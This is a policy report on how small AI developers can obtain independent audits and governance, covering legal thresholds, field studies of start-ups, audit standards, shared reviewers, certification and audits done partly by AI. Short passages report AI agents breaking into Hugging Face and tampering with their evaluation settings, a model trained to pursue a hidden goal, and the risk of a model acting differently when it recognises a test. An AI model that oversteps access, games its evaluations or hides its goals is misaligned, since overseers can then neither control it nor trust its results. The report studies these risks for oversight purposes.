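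The lab could also keep the model to itself, as Safe Superintelligence had done with its work as of July 2026. In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks, but this lab doesn't need a framework. It could run a very capable model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. A model can do harm without having customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

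### The arguments for and against exempting small developers

The burden of fixed costs is the most obvious reason to exempt small developers. A rule that makes small companies close or sell to larger ones protects the companies it was mainly meant to restrain. The EU extended relief to small mid-caps partly so that companies wouldn't suddenly face the rules for large enterprises as they grew.

Regulators also have limited time, and one that tried to supervise every developer might miss the few cases that matter. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that five to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or find a better measure. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. That would be enough to assign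 ten people to each of ten developers, but only one person to every two developers if there were 200.

These arguments are good for exempting a company that sells a scheduling tool, but much weaker for the lab with 60 staff, which must have had a lot of money to train its model. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. One per cent of that would pay for six internal auditors at the average US cost. Newer chips may lower the cost of training, but a lab that can spend even a fifth as much on a training run can afford one auditor.

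Revenue is therefore a poor measure of what such a lab can pay, since its money comes from investors rather than customers. It is an even worse measure of danger, since a stolen model is just as useful to the thief whatever the lab's revenue. The best argument for a revenue threshold is that companies with high revenue tend to have many users, so more people are exposed when something goes wrong. That makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not for a single catastrophic attack.

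Headcount is a better reason to adjust the requirements, because a lab with 60 people may struggle to find someone competent who hasn't worked on the model. That justifies changing how the lab is checked, but not exempting it from checks. The EU's code comes closest to this. A lab falls under the rules because of computing power, and its size affects only how it complies. In California and New York, labs with low revenue don't have to publish a framework at all. The EU's approach is better suited to a small lab with a powerful model, although it lets the board assess its own company, which is a weak substitute for assurance.

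Thresholds based on computing power have problems too. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Developers also keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that would once have needed enough computing power to reach it. It also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, which worried the code's drafters. And a developer could stop training just below the threshold, much as some US companies seem to have kept their public float just below one.

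The drafters suggested thresholds that also take a model's capabilities into account. These would match the danger more closely than any measure now in law. But someone would have to test the model before anyone knew which rules applied, and at a small lab the people who built the model would probably also be the ones testing it.

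## Field studies of governance in small AI companies

Field studies of small AI companies have mostly covered ordinary businesses that sell things like shopping recommendations, medical diagnostics or language lessons. They are useful for understanding governance with few staff and little money, but they are a poor guide to what a lab with 60 staff and a frontier model would do.

### Inside a ten-person start-up

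The most detailed account is *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026). Simon Jarvers was the AI governance officer at the start-up in the study, and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos was an academic with no connection to the company. They used "insider action research", in which a member of an organisation tries to solve one of its problems and studies the attempt.

The start-up uses other companies' models to build AI tools that train and support industrial workers. It had about ten people in development and related roles, and was certified for its management of information security (ISO 27001) and AI (ISO 42001). Its products weren't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones were.

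Despite the certificates, governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. Jarvers had been working alone, translating the law into terms engineers could use and asking for their attention while they were trying to launch products.

To involve the others, Jarvers reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements under six headings, such as data governance and human oversight, and went through them with the chief technology officer. Jarvers left out duties that mainly concerned the company's leadership or external verification.

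The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most the company's leaders would allow. Jarvers fitted it into a two-day strategy meeting that was already scheduled. Three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner took part. They split into three groups, and each group took two of the headings and wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and what they could do next. Then everyone placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort.

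Some requirements matched work the developers already wanted to do. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the developers wanted logs so they could diagnose errors that customers reported. The product already met other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI.

The developers were much less keen on technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance, which were in the corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit". They looked for risks whenever they tested or reviewed code, and thought a formal process would help auditors more than it helped them. They also couldn't tell which data rules applied to companies that don't train their own models. The European Commission still hadn't published the simplified documentation form it was required to provide for small companies, so any documents they wrote might have been in the wrong format.

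Internal auditors would especially need the records that developers considered least useful. A team may be good at spotting risks informally, but an outsider can't check how it does so if the team keeps no record.

### Eight weeks later

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks:

| Task | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up logging | About 32 hours | Works, but identifies the customer organisation and not the person who checked the AI's output |
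| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | The product already complied, so the company only had to document this |
| Draw diagrams of the system | About 8 hours | Covers part of the required documentation; developers saw negligible value beyond compliance |

The total of 42 hours is about 1.3% of the time that ten full-time staff work in eight weeks, but it covers only first steps towards three of the 14 requirements and leaves out most of Jarvers's own preparation.

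Even the logging, which the developers wanted, had to fit around other work. When they ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them one more day, because a longer delay could have made the company miss an important customer deadline. They finished in time.

In a survey straight after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with improvements in product quality for limited time and resources. Even so, their attitudes to governance had improved somewhat. One now saw it "less like a necessary evil", and four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on and carry out new measures together.

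### What eight people can and can't show

This start-up had a governance officer, two certificates and leaders who volunteered for the work. If it still struggled to find time for governance, many small companies without those advantages probably do too. The study also shows that a team this small can turn legal text into finished work within two months.

The survey can't show how common its findings are. Its eight respondents were colleagues at one company. Even if they had been a random sample of developers at small AI companies, the share who agree that governance competes with product quality could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. The survey also asked for their names, and their answers went to the person who had organised the workshop, so they may have been polite about how useful it was. Their answer about time and resources is more believable because it was less flattering.

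The study also had no comparison company, so it is hard to know how much the workshop achieved. The developers had already planned to install the logging software for debugging and might have done so anyway. And eight weeks is too short to find out whether the new attitudes last.

### Checking for bias on a small budget

An older study, *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), suggests how companies manage without a governance officer. Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups but also at a few listed companies, a venture capital firm and a city government. Seven worked at organisations in the lowest resource category, which generally had fewer than 15 employees.

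Nearly all the organisations worried about releasing biased models, but their methods for finding bias were underdeveloped. One pet-care start-up, which trained its model on videos of dogs, couldn't afford to train it several times and keep the best version, as large technology companies often do. The model sometimes got worse when the start-up added new data, so the company put off adding more varied data until users needed it. This kept the product stable but could have left biases in place for longer.

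Other companies relied on the user to catch mistakes. An executive at a diagnostics start-up considered the model's blind spots low-risk, because a bad outcome would be "a $300 procedure instead of a $50-60 procedure". Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not agree. They also cite research in which people tended to defer to a model even when they would have done better alone, so a human check may catch fewer errors than these companies assumed. Some companies hire consultants to look for such problems, but Hopkins and Booth considered this too expensive for organisations with so little money.

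The researchers found interviewees through cold emails and personal contacts, and several companies declined because they "don't do ML" (machine learning). Interviewees had described companies that advertised machine learning but didn't do it. The sample may therefore lean towards people who had thought about the subject.

Practice in the industry as a whole seems to have improved since then. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist roles, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. The researchers still conclude that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to get organisational support, but their main example dates from 2021, so the comparison may be out of date. Most of the evidence is also self-reported.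 Interviews were the method in 106 studies, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

### Depending on a larger company

Small developers often build on a larger company's model, which saves them work but limits what they can check. A property company in Hopkins and Booth's study stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. Users of two language-learning start-ups expected translations as good as Google's, but neither start-up could afford Google's system, so they built their own and reduced what their products could do.

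Larger companies may also influence how their smaller partners behave. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports an early 2021 survey of 225 AI start-ups, which had an average of 36 employees. Start-ups that got data through a collaboration with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have written ethics principles, after adjustments for size, location and some differences in who responded. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether large companies encourage their partners to adopt principles or prefer partners that already have them.

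Overall, 58% of the start-ups had principles. The share was about 75% among those with more than 50 employees and 60% among smaller ones. (These figures can't all describe the same companies, since the overall share would have to lie between the other two, so the breakdown presumably covers a different subset.)

More than half of the start-ups with principles said they had given something up to follow them. Across the sample, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some of their training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. So the principles affected what some companies did, though a large minority of those with principles had taken none of these steps. The companies were reporting on themselves, and some might have done the same things without any principles. Only 6% of the companies contacted replied, and those proud of their record may have been more likely to take part.

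A later survey round produced nearly the same result. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reported that 59% of the 376 start-ups that responded had principles, with a response rate of 8%. Having principles was unrelated to later funding, but start-ups that had taken costly steps, such as dropping data or refusing business, tended to raise more. Investors may reward such steps, or companies that attract investors easily may be better able to afford them.

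Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question whether there is a gap between principles and practice. Their fieldwork at three AI start-ups suggested that principles and practice develop together, according to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos. The workshop partly supports this view, because the developers found that they already met several requirements they hadn't thought of as governance. But the view doesn't fit the formal risk process, which the law required for high-risk systems and the developers didn't want.

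### What investors and customers ask for

Investors and customers can push a small company to gather better evidence, but they can also push it to produce better-looking numbers. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage US start-ups, and many described pressure to make their numbers look better. One said that accuracy had to be at least 90%, and that the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. Top-3 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the model's three best guesses, while top-5 accuracy allows five guesses.

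A model might be right 70% of the time on its first guess, 85% of the time within its first three guesses, and 91% of the time within its first five. According to one entrepreneur, people who see a figure that begins with a nine, such as the 91% here, "don't even think about what it's measuring".

Another entrepreneur had trained a model on varied data so that it would work better in the real world, which made its accuracy look worse than that of competitors who used easier data. Many of the entrepreneurs said they cared about scientific rigour and tried to maintain it internally, whatever their marketing claimed. Winecoff and Watkins relied on the entrepreneurs' own accounts, and founders have an obvious reason to describe themselves as more careful than their rivals.

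Customers can also push companies towards better governance. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which work on explaining a model's decisions got more support once customers visibly wanted it. A security or AI questionnaire would be an obvious way for business customers to express such a demand, but these studies don't establish that questionnaires are the main pressure on small developers. At the ten-person start-up, leaders who expected future legal requirements started the governance work, although the company kept its security certificate for business reasons.

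### Small teams and short lines of communication

Survey data suggest that small companies are less likely than larger ones to have someone responsible for AI governance. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 36% of small companies had a governance officer, compared with 62% to 64% of larger ones, and 41% provided annual AI training, compared with 59% to 79%. These figures cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and only 35% of respondents' companies did both. Dataversity reports, apparently from the same survey, that about 75% of companies of all sizes had a policy on using AI, but fewer than 60% had designated governance roles or a plan for responding to incidents.

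Among organisations that use AI, size may matter less. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* (2026) found that 42% of micro, small and medium-sized organisations in Ireland and 44% of large ones were actively using AI, and that the large ones weren't ahead in AI policy or governance maturity. The two surveys may differ partly because they measure different things. A company of any size can write a policy, but a governance officer is a fixed cost that small companies find harder to afford.

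At a small company the officer is also likely to have other work. Jarvers interpreted the law, designed the governance process, promoted it, interviewed developers for the system diagrams and studied the results. The chief technology officer approved the governance plan and also decided how much time it could take from customer work. Hopkins and Booth found that individual staff at smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions than those at large technology companies, but fewer resources and less developed processes. One person can therefore easily improve governance, or drop it under pressure.

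A small company's main advantage should be that everyone can talk to everyone else. One 90-minute workshop reached eight of about ten people at the start-up. Reaching the same share of a company with 1,500 staff would have taken Jarvers 150 such workshops. More governance staff don't guarantee that colleagues will pay attention. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team coached colleagues on responsible AI (RAI) and gave them training materials, but those colleagues still largely ignored its assessment templates. One data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

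But short lines of communication help only if people use them. Before the workshop, the start-up's developers seldom asked Jarvers about governance, though they could have done so any day.

### Did anyone check independently?

These studies of small companies describe policies, documents, tests by the people who built the product, and what founders and staff said about all of these, but none includes direct observation of an independent check.

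Some of the companies had probably been through an outside audit, since certificates like the start-up's normally require one. That audit would have covered how the company manages AI and security, but ISO 42001 doesn't certify that a particular product meets the AI Act. The closest item to an outside audit in the start-up surveys is "sought expert advice", which 35% of companies reported in 2021 and 36% in the later round. An expert who advises a company may be independent of it, but giving advice is not the same as providing assurance. Deng and colleagues mention that more companies are using "internal audits" to assess how transparent their models are, but these could easily be in-house.

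At the ten-person start-up, Papakyriakopoulos came closest to being an independent reviewer. He had no stake in the company, met Jarvers every week and challenged claims that overstated what the workshop had achieved. But he reviewed the research, and nobody in the study had the same role for the company's AI.

The clearest example of an outside check on a model comes from Winecoff and Watkins's interviews. One entrepreneur, whose company needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had academic collaborators independently validate its models to make sure they worked on new data. The company's varied training data made it look worse than its competitors, and investors had dismissed its scientific work as "science projects". The entrepreneur said customers were much more receptive to "the FDA stamp" than to statistics.

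## Ways a small AI developer can get independent checks

The start-up whose academic collaborators validated its models had a strong reason to seek outside validation, because it couldn't sell its product without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Most small AI developers face no such requirement and have to arrange independent checks themselves. They could give an employee the job part-time, hire a single auditor, pay a firm, share a reviewer with other companies, get a certificate, rely on their supplier's checks or hand some of the work to an AI model. Nearly all the experience with these arrangements comes from other kinds of business.

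### What the audit standards expect of very small teams

The Global Internal Audit Standards apply to audit teams of any size, including a team of one. The Chartered IIA's *Small Internal Audit Functions Guidance and Tool Kit* defines a small team as one with three or fewer full-time auditors.

The standards apply to small teams too. A team can depart from a requirement if it achieves the purpose another way, but the chief audit executive then has to tell the board what the team did instead, why, and what difference it makes. For example, an auditor who works alone has no colleague to check the quality of her audits, so someone outside the audit team has to help. For teams that can't afford a full outside review, the Chartered IIA suggests cheaper versions, such as reviewing only the riskiest audits or using a reviewer from the compliance department, though a ten-person developer is unlikely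 to have one.

Small teams won some of this flexibility by objecting to the draft standards. They argued that writing an audit strategy would take time away from audits, and that regular outside assessments of their work were too expensive. Teams of all sizes disliked the proposed assessment rules, and the IIA (2024) reported that 53% of the 433 people who responded about them disagreed. The IIA kept the assessments but dropped a plan to limit how often a team could assess itself and have an outsider confirm the result.

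The flexibility is sensible, but it works only if the board reads the explanations and objects to bad ones. The Chartered IIA also suggests that a small team decide whether it wants to meet all of the standards or "maybe 95% of them". The choice of which 5% to drop matters, because a board loses little if the auditor reports verbally on a minor audit, but loses most of the value of internal audit if the auditor takes instructions from the chief executive.

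### When reviewers check their own work

The standards presume that auditors can't be objective about anything they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. At a 12-person developer, the reviewer will probably be one of the most experienced people, so colleagues will ask her for help with difficult or dangerous work. Each time she does more than advise, she should stop auditing that area for a year. If she does this in the three riskiest of ten areas, she can audit only the seven less risky ones.

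Larger organisations have this problem too. Monzo's *Group Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that the British app-based bank, which had more than 1,000 staff in early 2020, was short of executives, so its chair, Gary Hoffman, oversaw the legal, operations and people teams from February to June. The board kept him out of decisions about those teams and considered him independent for all other purposes. In April 2021, ten months after he stopped overseeing the teams, he became interim chair of the audit committee while the usual chair was away, according to Monzo's *Group Annual Report 2021* (2021). Monzo disclosed all of this, and the 12-month presumption applies to auditors, not directors. But a start-up with three directors will probably have to make similar arrangements, since Monzo had to with ten.

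A small developer could keep a list of everything its reviewer has worked on and hire a contractor to check those areas. Two companies that don't compete could swap reviewers for a week or two each year. The swap would require little beyond the reviewers' time, and neither reviewer would have helped build what they were checking.

### Employees, lone auditors and contractors

Having an employee review colleagues' work one day a week would cost about $43,000 a year, based on the average US cost of an internal auditor. This is close to the cheap option that Schuett mentions. It would be more independent if the reviewer reported to a director from outside the company, who also decided their bonus and whether the role continued. This report would class that arrangement as an in-house audit with a good reporting line, but the reviewer would still spend the other four days working with the people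 under review.

Start-up employees who own shares also have a reason to find that a model is ready, because a successful launch could make those shares worth a fortune. Full-time auditors may have the same incentive if they are given equity. In July 2025, Monzo advertised for an audit manager at £80,000 plus equity (Monzo, *Internal Audit Manager*, 2025). Equity might be harmless at a large bank, where a single audit is unlikely to affect the share price much, but a small developer should probably pay its auditor in cash.

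A full-time auditor has no other job at the company to protect. If she spends 40% of her time on planning, follow-up and training, she has about 28 weeks a year for audits, enough for three to six of the length Schuett proposes. Chartered IIA warns that audit heads in this position can end up doing audits instead of leading the function. It recommends a simple plan based on judgement, short reports and regular conversations with the chair of the audit committee. She may also work alone for a long time, since only 13% of the smallest North American teams had recruited for a new position in the year before a 2024 survey, according to The IIA's *Small Audit Functions, Large Audit Abilities*.

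Contractors are easier to keep independent, because they can work for a few weeks, report to the board and leave. But in the same survey, only 32% of the smallest audit teams used outside help, compared with 60% of all teams. The teams with the fewest skills bought the least outside help, probably because they had the smallest budgets. Three weeks of an employed auditor's time would cost about $14,000, and a firm would charge more.

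IIA-Australia's *Small Internal Audit Functions* advises organisations to know what they want before they hire a provider. This can be hard for founders who have never seen an audit. They might ask a firm to "review our AI governance" and receive a 30-page report on whether their policies have the right headings. It would be more useful to ask the firm to check whether the last three releases passed every test the company says it requires.

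A small developer can also borrow people to do audits. The Chartered IIA suggests secondments, guest auditors from other departments, and agreements under which the team being audited supplies some of the staff. The last would be a bad idea for safety tests, because the testers would be helping to audit themselves. The IIA quotes a trainer who recommends recently retired people. A developer might ask an engineer who left a year or two ago, if she has sold her shares.

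### How Monzo's audit team grew

Monzo's annual reports show how a company can move between these arrangements. The *Group Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes internal audit as the bank's third line of defence and says the audit committee reviewed the results of several audits that year. In the next financial year, the board approved a new internal audit function and charter, and the audit committee appointed new internal auditors.

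In the year to February 2021, Monzo employed a head of internal audit, and the accounting firm KPMG supplied the rest of the team. The bank planned to have half of the team in-house within 12 months and all of it by its 2023 financial year, if the change brought the benefits it expected. It also planned to keep a budget for outside specialists it couldn't justify employing. Later documents suggest it broadly followed the plan. An undated job advert, Monzo's *Senior Internal Audit Manager*, describes an in-house team with "co-source support". Under Monzo's *Internal Audit Charter*, a chief internal audit officer reports to the audit committee at least once a year on whether the team meets the global standards.

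Monzo had its own head of internal audit before it had its own audit team, which seems a good order for a growing AI developer to copy. The head can decide what needs auditing, tell contractors what to look for and notice when their work is poor. Monzo gave the role some protection by letting its audit committee appoint and remove the head, and the committee met the auditors without managers after each of its meetings. Monzo also asked the audited staff for feedback after each audit, which is more doubtful because it could teach auditors to be agreeable.

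Despite this, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, later fined Monzo £21 million because its controls against financial crime hadn't kept pace with its growth between October 2018 and August 2020. Some customers had opened accounts with false addresses such as Buckingham Palace. The FCA also found that some of the staff who monitored transactions lacked experience or training, which an auditor could have discovered by interviewing them. In August 2020 the regulator barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but the bank went on to sign up more than 34,000 of them by June 2022.

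Monzo had some form of internal audit throughout this period. The auditors may have missed these problems, or managers may have acted too slowly on their reports. In the year to February 2021, the audit committee discussed how the bank would fix areas that the auditors had rated unsatisfactory.

Monzo had about 600,000 customers in 2018, according to Morningstar's *UK fines digital bank Monzo over anti-financial crime system failings*, and more than 4 million in 2020. An audit plan designed for the bank in 2018 would have been badly out of date by 2020. An AI developer's risks could grow even faster, because it can release a much more capable model without hiring anyone.

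### Sharing a reviewer

If six small developers shared one full-time auditor, each would pay about $36,000 a year and get nearly eight weeks of her time. She would depend less on any one company than its own employee would, and by her third or fourth company she would have a good idea of which practices are normal. English councils have shared audit teams for years, so the arrangement can work where organisations do similar work and don't compete.

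Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose that companies, regulators and community groups sign a common ethical charter for AI, and that an independent body audit whether they keep to it. Start-ups could use "lite" versions of the requirements and share resources. The body would track measures such as the percentage of high-impact projects that had an ethics review before launch, with a target of 100%. This percentage is easy to calculate, but a company could reach the target with cursory reviews. Torkestani and Mansouri acknowledge that they have no pilot data and outline a trial of six to 12 months.

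Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing an auditor. A developer may not want someone who spent last month inside a rival, even if she has signed a good confidentiality agreement. Sharing would be easier for companies that build on the same supplier's model for different markets than for companies that train their own. A shared auditor's weaknesses would also affect every company she audits. If she doesn't understand attacks on AI agents, none of those companies will be properly checked for them, though each may believe it has been.

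The same companies could share an outside director, who would need only a few days a year at each. This may be the better place to start, since the reviewers described so far are of little use without someone independent to report to.

### Certification against ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as particularly useful for companies that operate internationally or want a certificate. To get one, a company writes down its policies, risk assessments and responsibilities and puts them into practice. A certification body then reviews the documents and checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body comes back every year.

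The standard also requires the company to audit itself, using objective and impartial auditors. But the results need only go to the relevant managers, so a company can meet this requirement without an internal audit function that answers to the board.

Certification involves a visit from an outsider, and customers recognise the certificate. But the ten-person start-up in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study was certified, and its AI governance still existed mainly in one employee's head. Gomez and colleagues point out that security certificates support only specific technical claims. ISO/IEC 42001 covers more of the organisation, but it doesn't test whether a particular model is dangerous.

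The price of certification varies with the size and complexity of the company. Certification bodies generally set the length of an audit partly by headcount, which keeps the cost down for a small developer. However, a lab with 40 staff and a very capable model may therefore get a shorter audit than a large call centre that uses a chatbot. The company chooses and pays the certifier, but an accreditation body can inspect the certifier's work, so certification is more independent than a consultant's report.

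### Relying on the supplier's checks

A company that builds on another company's model benefits from some of that company's testing for free. The supplier may have hired outside evaluators and employed hundreds of people on safety, which a firm of eight could not do. Almost every small developer that uses someone else's model relies on these checks to some extent, knowingly or not.

The supplier tested its own model, however, not the product built on it. Suppose a firm adapts a model to answer tenants' questions about their housing. The supplier may have checked that the model won't help someone build a weapon, but it won't have checked whether the product gives the right deadline for appealing against an eviction. Further training can also weaken the model's original safeguards. And the supplier can replace the model with a new version that the earlier tests don't cover.

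Joshi and colleagues list the risks of third-party AI tools as an unresolved problem and call for better documentation from suppliers. In information security, suppliers' reports often list the controls that the customer must operate for the supplier's own controls to work. An AI supplier could publish the same kind of list, with entries such as "we block these requests only if you leave this filter on". A small developer's reviewer could then check the filter in an afternoon instead of guessing where the supplier's responsibility ends.

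### Audits done partly by AI

AI models could help small teams most with tedious, high-volume work. A human auditor might read 50 log entries out of 10,000, while a model can read them all. Suppose ten of the entries record real breaches of policy, and the model flags nine of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. The auditor then reviews about 209 entries, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. She spends most of that time on false alarms, but she finds nine breaches, whereas a random sample of 50 would probably have included none.

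The evidence is weaker for audits that require judgement. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on an AI agent that investigated a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Models have improved a great deal since, so the current figures are probably higher. But the researchers knew there was something to find, while a small developer whose audit found nothing wouldn't know whether the model was safe or the agent had missed a problem.

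A capable AI auditor could tamper with the records, as OpenAI's agents did with their evaluation settings, so it should have read-only access to a copy of the records. It should also come from a different supplier than the model under audit, because two versions of the same model may miss the same problems.

A developer that uses an AI auditor still has to decide who acts on its findings. If the chief technology officer chooses the model, writes its instructions and reads its output first, the AI is a tool of management, however accurate it is. A person who answers to the board has to do those things instead and sign the report.

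### What governments suggest

In November 2024, the UK government published a draft of AI Management Essentials for consultation. This self-assessment questionnaire is mainly for start-ups and other small companies, and draws on longer documents such as ISO/IEC 42001. The questions cover ten topics, including risk assessment, bias, data protection and how people can report problems. The tool assesses how a company manages AI rather than whether its products work, and companies don't get a certificate for completing it.

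Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption, from October 2025, replaced ten voluntary guardrails with six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share information, test and monitor, and keep humans in control. The guidance has a short version for organisations new to AI and a longer one for specialists.

The Australian guidance is the easier starting point for a company with no governance, because it covers what to do first. The UK questionnaire is more useful to a reviewer, because each answer is a claim the reviewer can check. If the company says it keeps a record of all its AI systems, the reviewer can ask for the record and look for systems missing from it.

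Both mostly rely on companies to assess themselves, which was unreliable even for financial controls. A small company could fix this cheaply by letting its outside director pick five of its self-assessment answers each year and ask to see the evidence for them.

### Three examples

The companies below are invented, and the figures are illustrative. The figures are based on everyone working 230 days a year, auditors spending 40% of their time on work other than audits, and an audit taking 80 to 100 person-days at the two larger companies. That audit length is one reading of Gomez and colleagues' sample plan.

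| | 8 people adapting an existing model | 60 people training their own | 300 people with a model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | A contractor for 10 days a year | One full-time audit head and 42 days of outside specialists | An audit head, two auditors and 150 days of outside specialists |
| Who receives the findings | One outside director | Two outside directors | An independent board committee |
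| Checks on the model | The supplier's tests, plus the company's own tests of the product | Outside evaluators before each of two releases a year | Outside evaluators before each of three releases, plus a yearly external audit of the company |
| Staff time per year | 20 days (1.1%) | 340 days (2.5%) | 1,110 days (1.6%) |

The first company sells the housing assistant. Its staff spend 12 days a year keeping test records, four days rerunning the tests when the supplier changes the model, and four days answering the contractor's questions. The contractor costs $15,000, at an assumed rate of $1,500 a day. Nobody independent checks the underlying model on the company's behalf. Between the contractor's visits, nobody looks at what the assistant tells tenants unless a customer complains.

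The second company trains a model that writes software for factory machines and is well behind the frontier in everything else. Its audit head accounts for 230 of the 340 days. Engineers spend 30 days helping with audits, 60 fixing what the auditors find and 20 assisting the outside evaluators. At the average rate in Eulerich and Lohmann's survey, a company of this size would have about a sixth of a full-time auditor. This company has one full-time auditor, but she and the specialists can still complete only two audits a year. If they examine the safety tests and incident response this year, then security, monitoring after release and the decision to release will have to wait.

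At the third company, the audit team accounts for 690 days. The other 420 are spent helping with five audits (100 days), fixing problems (200), and assisting the external auditor and the evaluators (60 each). Five audits could cover one catastrophic risk from the capability tests to the release decision, but only parts of the others. Even if the auditors do everything well, they could miss a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The board might also accept a danger to the public after hearing about it.

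The company with 60 staff has the heaviest burden for its size, because it poses too much risk to rely on a contractor's yearly visit but is too small to spread the cost of a full-time auditor. Different assumptions would change the percentages. If it shared its audit head equally with one similar company, the share of its staff time spent on auditing would fall to about 1.6%, but it would get only about half as much auditing.

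### When the necessary checks are beyond the company's means

These arrangements stop working when a small team builds something that needs a large company's checks. If the third company's model belonged to a lab with 60 people, the same 1,110 days would take up 8% of its staff time. At a lab with 15 people, they would take up 32%, and three of the 15 would be auditors. The smaller lab would have to either skip most of the checks or do much less research.

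An investor, a government or a foundation could pay for audits through a fund that an outside director controls and the founders can't redirect. This suits labs whose investors already spend many millions on computing power and could add 1% for auditors. But an investor who wants a quick launch is poorly suited to funding checks that might delay it, and taxpayers may ask why they should cover a private company's safety costs. Funding also doesn't increase the supply of qualified auditors, and a well-funded lab such as Safe Superintelligence is likely to find it harder to recruit them than to pay them.

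Several labs could share a team of specialist auditors. This would make better use of scarce specialists, and because the team would have other clients, it could refuse one that tried to influence it. But the labs with the most dangerous models are also the most secretive and the least likely to admit someone who works for a competitor. If two labs wanted to release a model in the same week, one would have to wait and might release without the audit, which a regulator could forbid but a voluntary scheme couldn't.

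The lab's remaining option is to limit what it builds until it can get independent checks. It might agree to cap the computing power it uses to train a model, or not to give a model certain abilities. A limit on computing power is easy to audit, since an accountant with no knowledge of AI could compare it with the data centre's bills, but it would have the same drawbacks as the legal thresholds based on computing power. A limit on abilities is more closely related to the danger, but by the time the lab discovered that a model had passed the limit, the model would already exist and a thief could steal it.

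A model from a lab with 15 people would be an additional danger whatever its competitors did. Founders will also object that the public gains nothing if a careful lab holds back while competitors continue, but that worry is more reasonable when one of six large companies is considering a pause. The harder problem is that founders who set a limit can also remove it, and are most likely to do so when they are about to reach it. They could make this more difficult by requiring an outside director's consent and by telling investors about the limit before taking their money.

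A limit on which models it trains is probably the best default for a small lab without independent auditors, because the lab can adopt one even if no suitable auditors exist. The lab could raise the limit in steps as funding or shared auditors became available. A team whose investors paid for a frontier model could have the money and computers to train it but still have to wait a year for someone qualified to check the work.
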